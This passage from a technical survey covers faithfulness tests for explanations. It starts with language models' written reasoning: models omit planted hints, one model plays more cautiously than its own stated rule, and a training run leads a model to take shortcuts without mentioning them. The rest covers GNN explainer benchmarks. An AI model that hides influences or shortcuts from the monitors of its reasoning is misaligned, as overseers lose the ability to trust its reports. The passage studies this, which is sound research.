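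Haiku did not always follow the rule it stated. In one hand, it estimated its chance of winning at 42%, restated a rule that meant raising above about 22%, and then only called, citing "marginal strength". In 218 of 1,928 decisions, Haiku broke its own rule and also differed from a reference strategy. In all but about one of these errors, it was too cautious. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, the error rate fell from 13.9% to 6.8%. Reading only the rule would therefore give the wrong idea of how Haiku played, although the remark about marginal strength may have been closer to the real reason.

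### Planting a hint

Another test checks whether the reasoning mentions something known to have affected the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered first without a hint, then with one pointing to a particular wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor … believes the answer is B". If the model switched to that answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

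The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint mattered, and so did the method of judging. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge and compared it with a pipeline that first searched for key phrases and then sent unclear cases to three other models:

| Hint | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, pipeline |
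|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The difference for the expert hint probably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, while Sonnet had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. Chen and colleagues' 2025 hint test, whose design Young followed, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, but Young's hints were more explicit and the judging more lenient, so the increase does not show that models have become more faithful.

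Comparisons are better supported when they come from a single test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length acknowledged hints much more often than other models. People who see only the final answer are less likely to learn about a hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer left it out in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint influenced the model. The reverse happened in 0.5%.

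Agents often get information from tools instead of directly from the user. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) placed the same information about a person's preferences either in the user's message or in a tool's output. When an answer matched the preference, they checked whether the reasoning included a decision to follow it. For all 15 models, the reasoning included this decision less often when the information came from a tool, with a gap of 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 at the low end and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B at the high end. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

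This may also be a problem for teams of agents, which get much of their information from each other's messages. However, each preference in the test had only two sides, so some answers would have matched it by chance, leaving no influence for the model to report.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful, because any short account of a large computation has to leave things out. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers. They also found that hints could affect answers through reasoning that never mentioned the hints. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes locating such effects by restarting the reasoning at different points and measuring how the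 final answers change.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled reasoning repeatedly, and one model had almost a 90% chance of mentioning the professor hint at least once in 16 attempts. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to mention the hint, a 13% chance per attempt would be enough to produce that result, and a user normally sees only one attempt. The objection shows that omitting the hint does not make the reasoning irrelevant to the answer, but a user who wants to know what influenced the answer would still not learn about the hint.

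### When training changes what the reasoning mentions

A model's written reasoning can also become less informative during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's reasoning. The model discussed shortcuts 61% less, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

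Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives more detail. The 61% refers to how often words related to such shortcuts appeared. Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common over the same period, so the model had not just stopped taking them. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often as before. This supports the penalty as the cause, although the affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

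After the change, reasoning that mentions no shortcut is weaker evidence that the model took none. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 30% of its solutions and never mentions one it did not take. If its reasoning omits 11.2% of the shortcuts it takes, a solution whose reasoning mentions none has about a 5% chance of containing one. If it omits 36.4%, the chance is about 13%. A mentioned shortcut would be equally strong evidence in both cases, but fewer would be mentioned in the second.

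Google says in its report, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning. Anyone using an agent's written reasoning to explain its actions would therefore need to know whether training had rewarded or penalised that reasoning.

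## Tests that remove or replace what the explanation points to

If drone B's message made drone A turn left, removing the message should change A's decision. If step 4 determined the mission's outcome, a different action at that step should change the return. Researchers can run these tests on any trained system because they don't need to know the correct explanation in advance. According to *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026), most evaluations without a known correct explanation use measures of this kind.

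### Four scores for one decision

Let G be the full graph, S the salient subgraph and F the policy's output. The scores for necessity and sufficiency are

Fid+ = |F(G) − F(G without S)|

Fid− = |F(G) − F(S)|

Kailas and colleagues also report the difference, Fid+ minus Fid−, which is high when an explanation is both necessary and sufficient. Their fourth score is

unfaithfulness = 1 − exp(−KL(F(G) ‖ F(S)))

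where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Unfaithfulness is 0 when the two outputs are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

Suppose A goes left with probability 0.80 when it has every message, 0.30 without B's message and 0.75 with B's message alone. If the explanation marks B's message, Fid+ is 0.50, Fid− is 0.05 and the difference is 0.45. The divergence is 0.8 × ln(0.80/0.75) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.25), which is about 0.007, so unfaithfulness is also about 0.007.

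Unfaithfulness is so low here because, for small changes in probability, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If B's message alone gave a probability of 0.50, Fid− would be six times as high (0.30) and unfaithfulness 25 times as high (0.175). Unfaithfulness measures only sufficiency, because calculating it never involves removing S.

Definitions vary between papers. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* equates Fid+ with sufficiency. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Betala and Agarwal, 2026) swaps the two formulas in its appendix. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the absolute value, which matters for messages that oppose the decision. If removing C's message raised the probability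 of a left turn from 0.80 to 0.90, Fid+ would be 0.10 with the absolute value and −0.10 without it.

### Redundant messages and oversized explanations

Now suppose that B and D both report the obstacle. A goes left with probability 0.80 if it has at least one of their messages and 0.30 if it has neither. C's message makes no difference.

| Marked messages | Fid+ | Fid− | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
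| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| B and D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B, C and D | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Removing B's message alone changes nothing, and neither does removing D's alone, so Fid+ gives B the same score as the irrelevant C. Fid− separates B from C, but the difference between B's Fid+ and Fid− is 0, which is ambiguous. The difference would also be 0 if A needed both B's and D's messages to go left, because B's message would then have a Fid+ of 0.50 and a Fid− of 0.50.

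Another problem, shown in the last two rows, is that adding the useless message from C does not lower the score, so an explanation that marks the whole graph gets the top score. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) warns that fidelity scores can favour redundant explanations, and uses agreement with human annotations as its main measure instead. Comparing explanations of equal size avoids most of this bias.

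### Blocking a message or deleting its link

A test can remove B's message by deleting the link between A and B, so that A's policy spreads its attention over the remaining drones, or by keeping the link and setting the message to zero, which leaves all the attention weights unchanged. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) shows that the two methods give identical results in networks that add up messages with fixed weights. The results can differ in networks that average messages, scale them by the number of neighbours, or use attention.

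In the original drone example, A's attention weights are 0.1 for itself, 0.5 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.3 for D. If a deletion rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1, and A goes left with probability σ(10(r − l)) as before, the results are:

| Change | A's vector | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.982 |
| Block B's message | (0.1, 0) | 0.269 |
| Delete B's link | (0.2, 0) | 0.119 |
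| Block D's message | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.982 |
| Delete D's link | (0.14, 0.71) | 0.997 |

D's message is all zeros, so blocking it has no effect. Deleting D's link does have an effect, because A then gives more attention to B. Deletion shows what A would do if D were out of radio range, while blocking shows whether the content of D's message mattered.

Di Mauro and colleagues tested how often the choice between deletion and blocking affects a comparison. They used integrated gradients to rank edges in two ways, one designed for each kind of removal, and scored each ranking with both kinds. The tests covered nine graph-classification datasets and three kinds of network. For the network that only adds up messages, the two kinds of removal agreed to within 0.00001 on every dataset, as the theory predicts. For the other two networks, they report 11 combinations of network and dataset, and in nine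 of them each ranking got the higher score under the kind of removal it was designed for.

A published ranking of explainers may therefore partly reflect whether each explainer removes edges the same way the test does. The evidence for this is weaker for GNNExplainer. Its rankings scored differently under the two kinds of removal in seven of the 11 combinations, but its deletion and blocking versions each did better under their own kind of removal in only four. Repeated runs of GNNExplainer also often gave different results.

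### Three explainers on blind robot teams

GATv2, the attention network in those tests, uses the same type of layer as the robot policies that Kailas and colleagues studied. They define removal as a change to the table of links, which could mean deletion or blocking.

Kailas and colleagues compared GNNExplainer, GraphMask and the attention read-out on simulated teams of three, four and five robots that could not sense one another. The robots had two tasks besides blind navigation. In blind passage, the team starts on one side of a wall and has to get through a narrow gap and regain its formation on the other side. In blind discovery, the robots search for a landmark, and at least two of them must reach it at the same time. The researchers ran 50 episodes in each condition and corrected their significance tests for multiple comparisons.

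With ordinary policies, GNNExplainer tended to have the best fidelity difference, followed by the attention read-out and then GraphMask. On unfaithfulness, the attention read-out was slightly better than GNNExplainer in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four. Kailas and colleagues attribute GraphMask's poor results to its yes-or-no masks, which cannot represent many weak influences.

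They then trained new policies with a penalty on attention entropy. The entropy of a robot's attention weights is highest when it attends equally to every teammate, so the penalty teaches it to concentrate on a few:

new loss = ordinary training loss + λ × attention entropy

With these policies, the attention read-out improved on both Fid+ and Fid− and overtook GNNExplainer, whose results were mixed. GraphMask's explanations became more sufficient but less necessary, so its fidelity difference hardly changed and remained the worst.

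Because the penalty changes the policy and leaves the explainer as it was, the result is useful to engineers who have not yet trained their robots, but it does not provide a better explanation of a policy already in use.

Some of the improvement may also come from the size of the mask values. If A attends equally to four drones, including itself, the read-out gives every message a mask value of 0.25. A test that multiplies messages by these values shrinks all of A's input to a quarter of its size, so Fid− can be poor even though the weights are those the policy used. When one weight is close to 1, that message passes through almost unchanged, so the score can improve even if the explanation ranks the same messages highest.

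The advantage was smaller when Kailas and colleagues moved the navigation policies to teams with up to three more robots than in training. The attention read-out did better in some of these cases and GNNExplainer in others.

### A gap in the theory behind the penalty

Kailas and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the penalty. They treat the attention weights α as a soft subgraph and 1 − α as everything outside it, and measure the distance between the two as

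D = Σ |2α_ij − 1|

summed over all pairs of robots. They conclude that lowering entropy increases D, and suggest that a larger D should make explanations more necessary and more sufficient.

The conclusion holds at the extremes but not in between, because a robot in a team of N contributes N − 2 to D until one of its weights exceeds one half. In a team of four, for example, equal weights of 0.25 contribute 4 × 0.5 = 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the same values as drone A's, contribute 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.8, which is also 2, although their entropy is lower (1.17 rather than 1.39).

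D can even fall along with entropy. Changing four weights from 0.6, 0.133, 0.133 and 0.133 to 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 lowers their entropy from 1.11 to 0.69 and their contribution to D from 2.4 to 2. The argument relies on entropy being highest and D lowest when the weights are equal, but the two need not move in opposite directions elsewhere.

Kailas and colleagues note that D is flat near equal weights and give this as a reason to train on entropy instead. Their experiments are evidence that the penalty helps the attention read-out, but the proof does not explain why.

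### What the penalty did to the robots' performance

Kailas and colleagues report little or no loss of performance from the penalty. This is a fair description of blind navigation, where five-robot teams even improved their success rate from 80% to 90%. The passage task is less clear:

| Robots | Reward, without → with penalty | Robots reaching their goals | Episodes without robot collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
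| 3 | 54.5 → 55.6 | 100% → 100% | 30% → 69% |
| 4 | 44.5 → 32.1 | 69% → 100% | 58% → 32% |
| 5 | 37.9 → 33.2 | 91% → 99% | 11% → 22% |

The four-robot team lost 28% of its reward. More of its robots arrived, but they collided with one another in about two-thirds of episodes, up from fewer than half. If each average comes from 50 episodes, the drop in reward is about 2.7 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be sampling noise. The drop could still be specific to one training run. In the discovery task, three-robot teams took about 30% longer with the penalty and four-robot teams about 42% longer, although times varied widely between episodes.

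Kailas and colleagues compute the fidelity scores by comparing the policy's outputs with and without the marked messages at each time step, then averaging over the episode. The robots never fly a mission without those messages, so the scores do not measure performance. A message could change many actions slightly without affecting whether the team arrives.

Averaging Fid+ over a flight can also hide the most important step. In a ten-step flight, an explanation with a Fid+ of 0.50 at the fork and 0 elsewhere averages 0.05. An explanation with a Fid+ of 0.06 at every step scores higher, although it hardly accounts for the turn. Blocking the marked messages for a whole flight and measuring the change in return would test their effect on the mission directly.

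### Replacing the action at a marked time step

Tests of influential time steps do measure the effect on the outcome. To evaluate AIRS, which scores steps by how well they help predict the return, Yu and colleagues replace the agent's action at the chosen step with a random one and let the episode continue. Their score is the relative reward difference:

RRD = |R_select − R_origin| / |R_random − R_origin|

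R_origin is the original reward, R_select is the reward after changing the chosen step, and R_random is the reward after changing a step picked at random. A score of 1 means the method did no better than random selection.

In the ten-step flight, a random action at the fork lowers A's expected return by 0.25, and a random action at any other step has no effect. A random action at a randomly picked step therefore lowers the return by 0.025 on average. The fork has an RRD of 0.25/0.025 = 10, while step 7, where A is already off course, has an RRD of 0.

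Yu and colleagues used five settings: cryptocurrency mining, an attacker moving through a chain-shaped network, the same attacker in a random network, driving, and an agent that rewrites malware to evade a detector. In each setting, they averaged results over 500 episodes and repeated the experiment 10 times. Because episodes were long in the driving and malware settings, they replaced a run of consecutive actions covering 5% of the episode in those two settings.

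AIRS had a higher RRD than all seven alternatives in each of the five settings. In the random network, its score was only 1.066. Changing the step it chose altered the reward by 1,539 points on average, compared with 1,444 for a random step and 1,491 for HIGHLIGHTS, the next-best method. Yu and colleagues say the difference in points is much larger than the ratio suggests, but AIRS leads HIGHLIGHTS by about 3% on either measure. Five of the seven alternatives did worse than random selection.

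The results also depend on how many steps the test changes. When Yu and colleagues replaced six mining actions or 30% of a drive with random actions, every method's score fell below 1. They suggest that so many random actions end an episode early wherever they occur. The results also depend on the filter that removes steps weakly correlated with the reward. Without it, every method's score for mining dropped sharply, so the importance scores alone do not account for the results.

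Yu and colleagues measured stability by training each method 10 times and comparing the importance scores. A linear regression that gives every episode the same explanation was the most stable, followed by AIRS. The regression had lower fidelity than AIRS in every setting, so a stable method isn't necessarily accurate.

The most direct alternative is to randomise each step in turn and see which matters most. This took almost six days for 500 driving episodes, compared with 13 minutes for AIRS. It took only 18 minutes for the short mining episodes, which is too slow for live use but practical for checking a method's choices afterwards.

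A high RRD is evidence that the action at a step influenced the outcome. The test only overrides the network's output, so it gives no evidence of how the network chose that action. RRD also uses absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the original action helped or hurt.

### When a cut graph is unlike anything in training

Random actions have real consequences in the simulator. Cutting a graph is more questionable because it can create an out-of-distribution input. Zheng and colleagues give the example of mutagenic molecules, where the accepted explanation is a nitro group. A subgraph containing only that group has two edges, while the GNN was trained on whole molecules. Its prediction may change because the input is unfamiliar, not because important information is missing. *GInX-Eval* (2023) argues that this risk is greater for graphs than for other data because graphs are discrete.

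The objection also applies to the robot teams. In the experiments of Kailas and colleagues, every robot is always linked to every other, so a graph with missing messages is unlike those the policy was trained on. Suppose that drone A chooses left or right at random whenever any message is missing. If it normally goes left with probability 0.80, every message would have a Fid+ of 0.30, including messages that normally have no effect on A's choice.

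How serious this problem is depends on the claim being tested. If an operator wants to know what A would do after losing radio contact with B, the test gives the right answer, because any confusion caused by the loss is part of what A would do. The test is less reliable as evidence that A used the content of B's message on a normal flight. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* notes that evaluations often still neglect the problem.

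### Removing only some of the edges

Zheng and colleagues respond with a robust version of fidelity that makes smaller changes to the graph. To test necessity, they remove a random part of the marked edges instead of all of them. To test sufficiency, they keep the marked edges and a random part of the rest. The score is the average over many random draws. They leave the network unchanged, which they consider essential because people who evaluate a model often cannot retrain it. In their experiments, the robust scores agreed with comparisons against known explanations better than the ordinary scores did.

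Partial removal can also distinguish cases that ordinary Fid+ cannot. Suppose an explanation marks B's and D's messages, and the test removes each with probability 0.5. If either message is enough for A to go left, the probability of a left turn falls only when both are missing, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected fall is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. If A needs both messages, the probability falls whenever at least one is missing, and the expected fall is 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.375. Ordinary Fid+ is 0.50 in both cases.

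The method is better suited to large graphs. Removing two of a molecule's 30 bonds leaves a graph close to the original, but drone A receives only three messages, so removing even one changes its input a lot.

### Retraining the network

Another response is to retrain the network on cut graphs, so that the graphs used in the test resemble its training data. *Zorro* (2021) describes the remove-and-retrain approach, which removes the features that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the network on what is left, and measures the loss of accuracy. A larger loss indicates a better explainer. *GInX-Eval* applies this approach to graphs by removing edges before retraining.

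Retraining has a drawback: it tests a different network from the one being explained. Suppose B and D always report the same obstacles, but A's policy has learned to rely only on B. A policy retrained without B's messages would learn to use D's and perform just as well. The test would score B's messages as unimportant, even though the original policy depended on them.

Zheng and colleagues distinguish between explaining a task and explaining a classifier. A subgraph explains a task if the rest of the graph adds almost no information about the correct answer, and it explains a classifier if the rest adds almost no information about the classifier's output. Neither implies the other. For example, a classifier that always gives the same answer is trivial to explain, however complicated the task. Under certain conditions, the two kinds of explainability are linked when the classifier makes very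 few errors. Retraining tests mainly concern explanations of the task.

*On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) applied a retraining test to four explanation methods on five datasets and found that the methods' performance depended on the dataset and the network. It concluded that retraining can be used to assess methods for a particular network, dataset and explanation size, but not as a general benchmark.

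### Scoring explanations by generalisation

Zhang and colleagues use retraining for a different purpose. They reason that an explanation that identifies the true cause of a label should help a network handle new kinds of data. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) takes five steps:

1. Divide a dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight.
2. Train a GNN on one part, run an explainer on it, and find the connected pattern that the explainer marks most often.
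3. Mark every occurrence of that pattern in the training graphs.
4. Train a new GNN with a penalty for being sensitive to unmarked nodes.
5. Test it on the other three parts and compare it with a GNN trained without the penalty.

The score is the percentage improvement in accuracy:

EGS = (accuracy with guidance − accuracy without) / accuracy without × 100%

Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models, using two artificial datasets, two datasets of real molecules, four kinds of GNN and eight explainers. As a check, they first guided the networks with the true explanations. In this check, the main results, for a graph attention network, were all positive, with scores from 0.01% to 10.58%. With another kind of GNN, the scores were negative in two parts of one molecular dataset, so even a correct explanation does not always help.

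These gains are probably overestimates, because Zhang and colleagues report only the best result among the three test parts. Even if guidance had no effect, random variation would usually make the best of three results positive.

On the mutagenicity data, most explainers improved generalisation, but much less than the true explanations did. On artificial graphs containing triangles, many explainers scored exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to their own procedure, so a zero here is not evidence of a bad explainer. The most common pattern was often a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs. The procedure then marked every node, so the penalty had nothing to act on and the guided network was the same as the ordinary one.

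The larger limitation is that EGS gives high scores to explanations that identify causes in the data, whether or not the network used them. If a GNN predicts mutagenicity from a harmless feature that is common in mutagenic molecules, a faithful explanation would point to that feature and probably score low, while one that wrongly credited the nitro group would score high. EGS therefore suits a chemist looking for the cause of mutagenicity, but not an engineer trying to find out what the network learned.

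### Testing whether an edge's effect is just noise

A removal that changes the output for one graph may not do so for similar graphs. *CastX* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind AIRS) addresses this with a statistical test. It makes a set of similar graphs by randomly adding and removing edges, then removes the edge being tested from each. It records a score for the network's original prediction with and without that edge, and takes the difference between the two average scores.

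To see whether chance could explain that difference, CastX pools all the scores, shuffles them into two random groups many times, and compares the groups' averages. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. CastX keeps an edge if its p-value is below 0.1 and otherwise removes it from the explanation.

In one mutagenic molecule, a carbon–carbon bond had an effect of 0.35 when that molecule was examined alone. Across the set of similar graphs, its effect was 0.03, with a p-value of 0.5, so CastX dropped it. In another example, CastX removed four bonds with p-values between 0.12 and 0.78 and stopped at an oxygen–nitrogen bond with a p-value of 0.076.

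CastX also preserved predictions better than the other methods compared across different explanation sizes. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.95 on molecules, 0.55 on Reddit discussions and 0.92 on descriptions of images. The best earlier methods scored 0.94, 0.54 and 0.84. A version that measured effects on single graphs instead of sets of graphs scored 0.93, 0.52 and 0.90, so using sets accounts for only a small part of the accuracy.

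Shuffling weakens the test because it breaks up the pairs of graphs with and without the edge. Suppose five graphs have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and removing an edge lowers every score by 0.05. CastX's test gives this consistent effect a p-value of 0.69 because the scores vary so much between graphs. A test that only swapped the two scores within each pair would give 0.06.

The threshold of 0.1, by contrast, is lenient, since it allows up to one in ten irrelevant edges to pass, or three in a molecule with 30 irrelevant edges. The test also doesn't solve the out-of-distribution problem, because randomly edited molecules may be as unfamiliar to the network as cut ones. A low p-value means that an edge's effect is repeatable across those edited graphs, but the network may still behave differently on real molecules.

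## Tests on problems where the right answer is known

A poor score on a removal test can mean that the explanation is bad or that the network handles graphs with missing parts badly. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by using problems where they know what the explanation should contain. They create artificial data in which a known pattern determines each label, train a network to predict the labels, and check whether an explainer marks the pattern. For teams of language-model agents, people supply the right answer by annotating logs of failed runs.

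### Planted houses

Ying and colleagues introduced the best-known example along with GNNExplainer. They attached 80 "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes. Each house has five nodes and six edges, which form a square with a triangular roof. The network has to predict whether each node belongs to a house and, if so, to which part. The correct explanation for a node in a house is that house.

Researchers usually score the result by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen house edge gets a higher importance score than a randomly chosen edge from elsewhere. A perfect explainer gets 1, and one that assigns importance scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

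The houses are still in use. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) calls them a common benchmark, and *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* includes them in its test data.

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) includes datasets that test other abilities. In one, the network must count star shapes, and in another it must detect a grid and a house together. In a third, the label depends on a node's distance from the nearest infected node. If a healthy node is far from any infection, the correct explanation contains every path of up to two steps that leads to it, because the network has to rule out an infection on all of them. If several short paths from infected nodes explain the label equally well, the explainer gets credit for the one it matches best.

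### When the network solves the task another way

The planted pattern determines the label, but the network may learn to rely on another feature that correlates with it. As with the Explanation-Generalization Score, a faithful explanation would then fail the test, and an unfaithful one that marked the planted pattern would pass.

In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) found such a shortcut in three standard datasets. In one of them, every graph has 25 nodes and contains either a five-node ring or a five-node house, and the network must determine which. A house has one more edge than a ring, so graphs with a house have 26 edges instead of 25. A network can therefore get every answer right from the average number of edges per node, without recognising either shape.

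Fontanesi and colleagues trained three kinds of network that classified every test graph correctly. They then compared the explanations with two possible answers: the planted shape, and the nodes with more than three edges, which raise the average. These are the scores on the ring-and-house data for class activation mapping, which divides the output into a contribution from each node:

| Network | Match with planted shape | Match with high-degree nodes |
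|---|---|---|
| Graph echo state network | 0.769 | 1.000 |
| Graph isomorphism network | 0.911 | 0.812 |
| Graph convolution | 0.843 | 0.965 |

The explanations of the echo state network match the planted shape only moderately well, but they match the high-degree nodes perfectly. Fontanesi and colleagues conclude that this network used the shortcut and the other two relied on the shapes. The scores for graph convolution do not fit this conclusion, since its explanations also match the high-degree nodes better than the planted shape. A more direct test would be to add an edge elsewhere in a ring graph and check whether the network's answer changes to "house".

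The shortcut is a property of the dataset that designers can remove. In a fourth dataset, the label is determined by the colour of a house, not the average number of edges. Class activation mapping and integrated gradients both scored at least 0.947 on this dataset for all three networks.

A network can also treat one answer as its default. If it answers "ring" whenever it finds no house, it never uses the ring, so no faithful explanation can recover the ring. An explainer may also score well by marking everything near the node, or score badly because the network was poorly trained. Faber and colleagues identified these problems in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (2021) and built three datasets to avoid them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the problems.

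A low score therefore does not show whether the explainer or the network is responsible. *BAGEL* (2022) makes the same point about comparisons with explanations written by people. *GInX-Eval* scored the known answers themselves with a removal-based measure of faithfulness, and they got only about 0.5 on all but one dataset. The networks may have used other patterns, or they may have handled the cut graphs poorly. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by building the network around a known algorithm, so that they know how it reaches an answer as well as what the right answer is.

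### Tracing simulated infections

Studies of temporal graphs less often use problems with known answers. Liu and colleagues tested MemExplainer on nine real-world datasets, and Li and colleagues tested GRExplainer on six. Xiong and colleagues instead simulated a disease spreading among 500 people, with 20 contacts in each time step. Five people are infected at the start, and nobody recovers. When an infected person meets a healthy one, the disease spreads with probability 0.1 if both wear masks and 0.9 otherwise.

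The model predicts whether a given person will be infected. It was 81.6% accurate, close to the limit of about 84% set by the randomness of transmission. To find the correct explanations, Xiong and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times and kept every chain of infection with a probability above 5%.

An explanation scores 1 if its top k events include at least one complete chain and 0 otherwise. The averages over different values of k were:

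| Method | Chain recall |
|---|---|
| Event Relevance | 0.844 |
| Event Relevance, event features only | 0.563 |
| Masking single events | 0.352 |
| Gradient × input | 0.125 |
| Event Relevance, last stage only | 0.104 |
| TGNNExplainer | 0.055 |
| TGNNExplainer with access to memory | 0.021 |

Event Relevance, which traces the output back through the messages that updated each node's memory, did far better than the alternatives. Restricting it to the last stage reduced its score from 0.844 to 0.104, strong evidence that the route through memory matters in this model.

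However, TGNNExplainer did no better when it had access to memory or when it started its search from different sets of events. Xiong and colleagues expected TempME to have similar weaknesses, but the problems with its public code kept them from testing it.

Even Event Relevance can miss part of a chain when it scores events separately. In one example, it gave a negative score to one of the three contacts in the true chain. Scoring sets of three events together ranked the true chain first, with a joint relevance of 1.13 against 0.73 for the next set.

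The high chain recall suggests, but does not prove, that the model passes information along the chains. The correct chains come from the simulation, and the model might rely on something simpler, such as how many unmasked contacts a person had. How much the model's accuracy weakens this explanation depends on how common infection is. If 75% of people were infected, always predicting infection would be 75% accurate.

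Event Relevance also credits every contact that relays information, so it may favour chains partly because of how it works. Running it on an untrained network would show how much of the 0.844 comes from the pattern of contacts alone.

### One attacker or two

Xiong and colleagues also adapted the planted houses to temporal graphs. Each graph represents a social network, and each edge has a time. A house built within seven time steps represents a group of attackers, while slower houses and all rings are harmless. The model had to detect whether a graph contained at least one attacker group, and it was 99.0% accurate. Counting edges would not have been enough, because slower houses are harmless.

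The main comparison used 450 graphs, half with one attacker group and half with several. Precision is the share of marked events that belong to an attacker group, and recall is the share of attacker events that the method marked. The last two columns are removal tests:

| Method | Precision | Recall | Fall in probability without marked events | Probability with only marked events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
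| Event Relevance | 0.874 | 0.535 | 0.843 | 0.565 |
| Event Relevance, event features only | 0.726 | 0.415 | 0.845 | 0.206 |
| Masking single events | 0.714 | 0.450 | 0.698 | 0.443 |
| Gradient × input | 0.290 | 0.171 | 0.255 | 0.006 |
| TGNNExplainer with access to memory | 0.265 | 0.171 | 0.316 | 0.188 |

The recall figures look low partly because they are averages over explanations of different sizes. A group has six events, so a one-event explanation can have a recall of at most 1/6.

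Masking single events worked about as well as Event Relevance when there was one group. Removing any of the six events breaks the house, so the model no longer detects an attack and each event scores high. With two groups, removing an event from one leaves the other intact, so the model still detects an attack and all 12 events score near zero. Masking has the same problem with Drone A's decision when B and D both report the obstacle.

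Masking's zeros are right in a sense, because none of the 12 events is necessary. The known answer includes all 12, though, so methods score well on this test if they find every sufficient cause. That suits an investigator looking for attackers, but someone asking which single event could have changed the model's output would want the zeros.

The removal tests mostly agree with the known answer, but the necessity test does not reliably measure how complete an explanation is. The version of Event Relevance that uses only event features does marginally better on that test than the full method (0.845 versus 0.843), even though it found fewer of the attacker events. Removing part of a house can be enough to change the prediction, so an explanation can do well on the necessity test without containing the whole house.

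### Political events, where no answer is known

For the political-events data, Xiong and colleagues had no correct explanations to compare against. Their model predicts which of 256 types of event will occur between two political actors, and it was right about 33% of the time. They took 50 correct predictions and tested the 20 events that each method ranked highest:

| Method | Fall in probability without marked events | Probability with only marked events |
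|---|---|---|
| Event Relevance | 0.098 | 0.173 |
| Event Relevance, messages only | 0.065 | 0.180 |
| Event Relevance, last stage only | 0.090 | 0.174 |
| Gradient × input | 0.003 | 0.198 |
| TGNNExplainer | −0.021 | 0.077 |

Event Relevance did best on necessity and gradient × input on sufficiency, although removing the events that gradient × input marked barely changed the prediction. If a prediction has many redundant causes among hundreds of thousands of events, 20 of them could support it without being necessary. TGNNExplainer did worst on both tests.

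The scores also conflict with the model description in the paper's appendix, according to which the embedding step copies each node's memory unchanged. If so, the last stage would read no events, and the full and messages-only versions of Event Relevance would give identical results, as they did for the attacker graphs. The results differ here, so the description or the scores must be wrong. Until this is resolved, the comparison is weak evidence of how much this model relied on its memory.

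Xiong and colleagues also examined individual explanations. For the prediction of a United Nations appeal to Poland's legislature, Event Relevance marked Polish protests from more than two months earlier and an accusation by the European Commission. TGNNExplainer marked unrelated United Nations dealings from the previous two days. Event Relevance's list is easier to understand, but this is evidence only of plausibility, and they had chosen predictions that news reports could help explain.

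### Constraints in a reactor-control problem

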